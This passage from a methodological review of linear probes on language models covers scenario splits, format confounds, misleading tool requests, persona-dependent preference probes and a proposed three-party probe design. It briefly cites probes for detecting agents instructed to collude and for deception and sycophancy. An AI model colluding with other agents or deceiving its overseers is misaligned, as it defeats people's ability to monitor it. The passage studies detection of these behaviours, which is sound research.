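It also helps to write every scenario both ways, with the user angry about the parcel in one version and another agent angry about it in the other, so that the topic doesn't indicate who is angry. But a probe can still learn cues that work in only one scenario, so the training and test data still need to be split by scenario. For example, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for agents instructed to collude reached an AUROC of about 0.60 to 0.66 when the training and test data shared scenarios, and about 0.55 to 0.60 when the test scenarios were new. The probe was weak even with shared scenarios, and it was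 of little use on new ones.

The number of scenarios also limits how precise a result can be. If a probe's accuracy varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of 15 points, then ten test scenarios give a standard error of about 5 points (15/√10), no matter how many versions of each the researcher writes. Li and colleagues allow for this by computing their confidence intervals over the 15 families of wording instead of the 75 held-out texts.

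### A format that matches the label

Splitting the data by scenario doesn't help if every prompt in a class shares a format. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, trained probes on Qwen3-14B to distinguish deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning problems (abduction is inference to the best explanation). They drew each type's 250 problems from a different benchmark, as is common in this research. At layer 32 of 40, a linear probe was 100 percent accurate in cross-validation.

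They then used regression to predict the activations using the benchmark, the number of answer options and the response length, and subtracted these predictions from the activations. A probe on what remained was about 33.5 percent accurate, compared with 33.3 percent for guessing.

This drop was almost certain to happen whatever the model represents. All the deductive problems come from one benchmark, so subtracting what the benchmark predicts also subtracts what the reasoning type predicts. Suppose two deductive problems have values of 4 and 6 along some direction, and two inductive ones have values of 9 and 11. The benchmark averages are 5 and 10. Subtracting them leaves −1 and 1 for both types, even if the direction represents the type of reasoning. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure may remove genuine signal.

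The experiment therefore doesn't establish the title's claim that the probe detected format. But it shows that the original score of 100 percent is not evidence about reasoning, because a probe that detected only which benchmark each example came from would score the same on the same data. No statistical correction can separate two labels that always coincide. Dadfar's comparison of numbered self-examinations with descriptions in ordinary prose has the same problem.

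### Misleading wording

Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, avoided most of these faults and still found a large drop. Their probes predict whether a user's request to a model with tools needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or comparison, and whether it changes something in the world, such as a booking. The three yes-or-no answers define eight classes. Much of the data consists of 210 families of eight requests, one from each class. No family is divided between the training and test data, and five of the 25 subject areas appear only in the test data.

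They also wrote 220 requests with a misleading cue. In one, the user mentions a report called "Current Stock", says that it lists 44 cables, and asks how many it lists. The title suggests that answering requires live data, but the answer is in the request. The table gives the percentage of requests for which all three answers were correct. Guessing would give 12.5 percent.

| Method | Main test, 920 requests | Misleading requests, 220 |
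|---|---|---|
| Probes on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters | 92.5 to 94.8 | 58.2 to 62.3 |
| Three text-only baselines | 83.3 to 86.0 | 35.9 to 38.6 |

The probes lost about a third of their accuracy, so they had relied partly on surface cues. But they still beat all three baselines, and their lead over the best one grew from 7–9 points to 20–24 points. The activations evidently contain information that word counts and sentence embeddings miss, though a stronger text classifier might narrow that lead.

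The loss of accuracy also varied with the kind of misleading prompt. On Llama 3.1 8B, the probe correctly classified 97 percent of the requests that mislead about changing the world, but only 67 percent of those that mislead about calculation. Two of the baselines scored 44 percent on the calculation requests, which is below chance, because the cue led them to the wrong answer. A single average over all the kinds would hide these differences.

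### One preference probe, seven personas

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether a probe for the preferences of the Assistant, the model's default persona, works when the model plays another character. These probes test who holds a preference, because the preferences belong to whichever character the model is playing. Reasoning types and tool requests, by contrast, don't involve a self.

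The researchers first measured preferences from choices. They showed Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B two tasks at a time, such as a maths problem and a request for a story, and let the model choose which to complete. They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which gives each task i an average utility μ(i) and a spread σ(i), so that

P(model chooses i over j) = Φ((μ(i) − μ(j)) / √(σ(i)² + σ(j)²)).

If two tasks have utilities of 1 and 0, each with a spread of 1, the model should choose the first about 76 percent of the time.

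The probe is a linear regression that predicts a task's utility from the residual stream at the token that ends the user's turn. The researchers fitted it on 4,000 tasks, used 1,000 to set the penalty on large weights, and tested it on another 1,000. To test it on new topics, they sorted tasks into 14 topics and left out one at a time.

| Test of the Assistant's probe | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen-3.5-122B |
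|---|---|---|
| New tasks, correlation with utility | 0.867 | 0.943 |
| New topics, correlation with utility | 0.834 | 0.872 |
| True against false statements, Cohen's d | 1.9 | 1.27 |

A baseline that predicts utilities from a separate text-embedding model did worse than the probe on new tasks for both models, and the gap was larger on new topics. The last row shows how the probe transfers to something that was not in its training data. If the scores are normally distributed, those values of d correspond to AUROCs of about 0.91 and 0.82.

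For the persona tests on Gemma, the researchers measured the preferences of 15 prompted personas and the Assistant, then selected six personas with different tastes: a mathematician, a strategist, a contrarian, a slacker, an AI called Aura that claims an inner life, and an evil character who enjoys causing harm. Each persona's instructions come before the task in the user's message.

The probe's predictions had a correlation of +0.243 with the evil persona's utilities. This is weak, accounting for only about 6 percent of the variance, but its sign is the opposite of what we would expect if the probe still predicted the Assistant's preferences as accurately as before, with errors unrelated to the evil persona's tastes. The evil persona's utilities have a correlation of −0.146 with the Assistant's, so such a probe would have a correlation of about 0.867 × −0.146, or −0.13, with the evil persona's.

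Each probe was trained on one of the seven personas and tested on another. Across all 42 such pairs, the probe's predictions correlated better with the tested persona's utilities than the training persona's utilities did. The probe's average correlation was about 0.44.

A further test kept the text fixed and changed only the persona. The researchers placed harmful and harmless replies under the assistant's label. In Gemma, at the end of the reply, the probe scored harmful replies 4.52 lower than harmless ones with the Assistant persona, but 1.15 higher with the evil persona. The text-embedding baseline, whose input also included the persona's instructions, scored harmful replies lower in both cases. At the end of the user's message in Gemma, and at both positions in Qwen, the gap shrank but did not change sign.

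Steering supports the claim that Gemma uses the direction. At layer 23, Gilg and colleagues added it to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from those of the other. The Assistant's probability of choosing a task was about 0.01 when they steered most strongly against it and 0.99 when they steered most strongly towards it. Under the six persona prompts, these probabilities averaged about 0.05 and 0.95. A random direction had no effect. The same method had no comparable effect on Qwen.

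When the researchers pushed along the direction to favour a task, the evil persona chose that task, even if it was helpful. This suggests that the direction doesn't represent how well a task fits the persona's instructions, because pushing along it should then always move the persona towards harmful tasks.

### How much the personas share

An abstract of *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* on the ICML website describes the preference representation as "largely shared across personas". The full paper, in its October 2026 revision, claims only that some preference information transfers, which fits the evidence better. Probes trained on one non-Assistant persona and tested on another made predictions that had an average correlation of 0.67 with the training persona's preferences and only 0.43 with those of the persona the model was playing.

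The weight vectors of the seven personas' probes also point in quite different directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.09. This is weaker evidence against sharing than it looks. For activations with covariance matrix Σ, the scores of two probes w and v have a correlation of

wᵀΣv / √(wᵀΣw × vᵀΣv),

which can be high when w and v are orthogonal. Suppose that the activations have a variance of 100 along the first axis and 1 along the second, with no correlation between them. The probes (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of zero, but their scores have a correlation of 99/101, or 0.98, because nearly all the variation comes from the axis they share. Comparing predictions is therefore a better test than comparing weights.

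Results conflict when a persona comes from fine-tuning instead of a prompt. At the best layer for each character, a probe trained on the original Llama-3.1-8B predicted the preferences of fine-tuned characters better than the original model's own preferences did. But a probe for Qwen's default Assistant correlated at −0.10 with the preferences of a copy fine-tuned to be a sadist, and a probe for the sadist correlated at +0.05 with the Assistant's preferences. The Qwen experiment differs from the Gemma one in model, size and method of creating the persona, so it isn't clear which difference stopped the transfer. Gilg and colleagues suggest that a larger model may have room to keep its personas' preferences separate.

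Training on more personas helps probes carry over to new ones. With the number of training tasks fixed at 2,000, the average correlation for a persona absent from the training data rose from 0.49 with one training persona to 0.71 with four. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, used personas to detect deception and sycophancy in Llama 3.2-3B. They averaged the model's activations while it played characters such as a whistleblower or a spin doctor, found the three main directions in which these averages differ, and gave the probe only an activation's coordinates along those directions. These probes transferred better between most pairs of datasets than probes on the full activations did, though some did worse on new examples from their own training dataset. Discarding most of the activation seems to remove cues that work in only one dataset.

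### Why good transfer counts against a reserved self

If a model represented the Assistant's preferences separately from everyone else's, a probe fitted to that representation would either still give the Assistant's preferences or give nothing useful when the model played the evil character. Instead, the probe's scores correlate positively with the evil character's preferences, and the scores for harmful replies reverse. This suggests that the direction partly represents what the current character prefers. When a probe for the Assistant works better on other characters, less of what it measures can be specific to the Assistant.

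However, all seven personas speak from the assistant's position in the conversation, so a direction used only for whoever writes the assistant's replies would pass all these tests. The results are therefore evidence against a special store for the Assistant character, but they don't show whether the model has one for whoever speaks from the assistant's position.

Testing the probe on other people's preferences would provide the missing comparison. When Gilg and colleagues added instructions such as "you adore cheese", changes in the probe's scores for cheese-related tasks correlated at about 0.95 with changes in the model's choices. A researcher could replace the instruction with a user message saying "I adore cheese" or "My neighbour adores cheese". The neighbour version is the better test, because a helpful assistant might come to favour tasks that its user enjoys. If the scores rose just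 as much for the neighbour while the model's choices stayed the same, the direction would represent anyone's liking, not specifically the model's.

Failed transfer is also hard to interpret. The near-zero result for the sadist could mean that Qwen stores the Assistant's preferences separately, or that fine-tuning moved a shared representation to a different direction.

### Tests passed, failed or never faced

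Most probes for self, user or other agents have faced only one or two kinds of transfer.

| Study | Tests | Passed | Failed, mixed or not reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Source | New wording; in some models, edits also carried over to a number game | New topics, since the fitting and held-out texts cover the same 15 kinds of content |
| Ye and colleagues | Source | Web text to correctly labelled dialogue | Scores follow style when style and label conflict |
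| Edelman and colleagues | Source | Random tokens to tool outputs that imitate a speaker | No class for another agent |
| Ardoin and colleagues | Source | Summaries with altered case, punctuation and length | Llama's probe also accepts another model's summaries |
| Ferrara | Subject and holder | Pain sentences to insults aimed at the assistant | Harm to others scores as high in most later layers |
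| Dadfar | Subject | New introspective prompts | Other prompts with the same technical vocabulary |
| Chen and colleagues | Holder: the user | Role-played chats to Reddit comments, for gender | The other three attributes on real people |
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | Holder: the user | Stated attributes to names and jobs | Prompts that mention the other person first |
| Metzgar | Holder: the user | New conversations | New names for the partners |
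| Zhu and colleagues | Holder: a character | Steering carried over to other questions in part | Gains mostly on false beliefs |
| Bogdan and Lindsey | Holder: characters | New lists of the same form | One set of weights on both lists and turn-taking |
| Sofroniew and colleagues | Holder: speakers | Stories to chats, for most emotions | Emotions that the speaker doesn't express |
| Gilg and colleagues | Holder: the assistant's persona | New topics; prompted personas in Gemma | A fine-tuned persona in Qwen; the user's preferences |

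One of the more convincing results is that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's probes transfer from stated attributes to names and jobs. A test on new conversations that reuse the same names and plot measures little more than ordinary held-out accuracy.

### A design for all three parties

No published study seems to have trained one probe to separate the self, the user and other agents, then tested it on held-out scenarios. Li and colleagues come closest, but their third party is the system message, and they compare distances instead of training a three-class probe. Ye and colleagues' role probes have five classes, but none is for other agents.

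A test of how well a probe carries over should independently vary a sentence's source, its subject and the name it uses. The system message could assign names such as Orin, Maro and Kestrel to the assistant, the user and a second AI system. A later message would then contain a sentence such as "Orin checks every date twice." Reassigning the names changes whom the sentence is about without changing its words, whereas replacing "I" with "she" changes both. The full prompts still differ in who has which name, but they contain the same words equally often, so a baseline that counts words can't identify the subject.

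Suppose that the training prompts always call the assistant Orin, the user Maro and the other system Kestrel, and that everyone talks only about themselves. A probe could then succeed by following source, subject or name. New combinations separate the three:

| Sender of the message | Who has which name | Sentence is about | A source probe gives | A subject probe gives | A name probe gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
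| Assistant | As in training | Orin | Self | Self | Self |
| User | As in training | Orin | User | Self | Self |
| Assistant | Assistant Maro, user Kestrel, other Orin | Orin | Self | Other | Self |
| Other system | Assistant Maro, user Kestrel, other Orin | Maro | Other | Self | User |

Three ways of assigning the names to the parties are enough for each name to belong to each party once. Combined with three senders and three names to write about, they give 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 prompts per scenario, or 1,620 prompts for 60 scenarios. The researcher could train on 40 scenarios and test on the other 20. The test prompts should also use three new names, because a probe could memorise the old ones.

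For the subject, a score clearly above 78 percent would be evidence that the model has combined the name in the sentence with the assignment that applies to identify whom the sentence is about. Beating the guessing rate of 33 percent isn't enough, because a linear probe could do so from the name and the assignment separately, as in the false-belief stories, by adding a score for one to a score for the other. Such a probe gets at least two of the nine cases wrong. To see why, take any two names under all three assignments, which makes six cases, and swap the two names' correct classes within each assignment. Each name still gets every class once, and each assignment keeps the same pair of classes, so the total score for the wrong answers equals the total for the right ones. The probe therefore can't rank the right class first in all six cases. Since this holds for any two names, at least two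 of the three names must have an error, which leaves at most seven of the nine cases right, or 78 percent.

Some details of the prompt could still give the answer away. The order of the parties in the system message has to vary, or a probe could learn that the first name belongs to the assistant. Most chat templates have no role for a second AI system, so its messages would have to arrive as tool results, and a probe might detect tool formatting instead of another agent. Putting some of that system's messages inside user messages, labeled with its name, would test for this. If the template adds an empty reasoning block to assistant messages, as Qwen3.8-27B's does, the researcher should run the test with and without the block.

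One of the names could be the model's real name, such as Qwen. If the probe classified "Qwen checks every date twice" as a statement about the assistant even when the user was named Qwen, it would be relying on what the model learned about that name in training.

In a sentence about someone's habits, the subject and the holder are the same. A second set, with sentences such as "Maro thinks that Orin guesses at dates", would separate them. Swapping the two names changes both the subject and the holder but keeps the same words.
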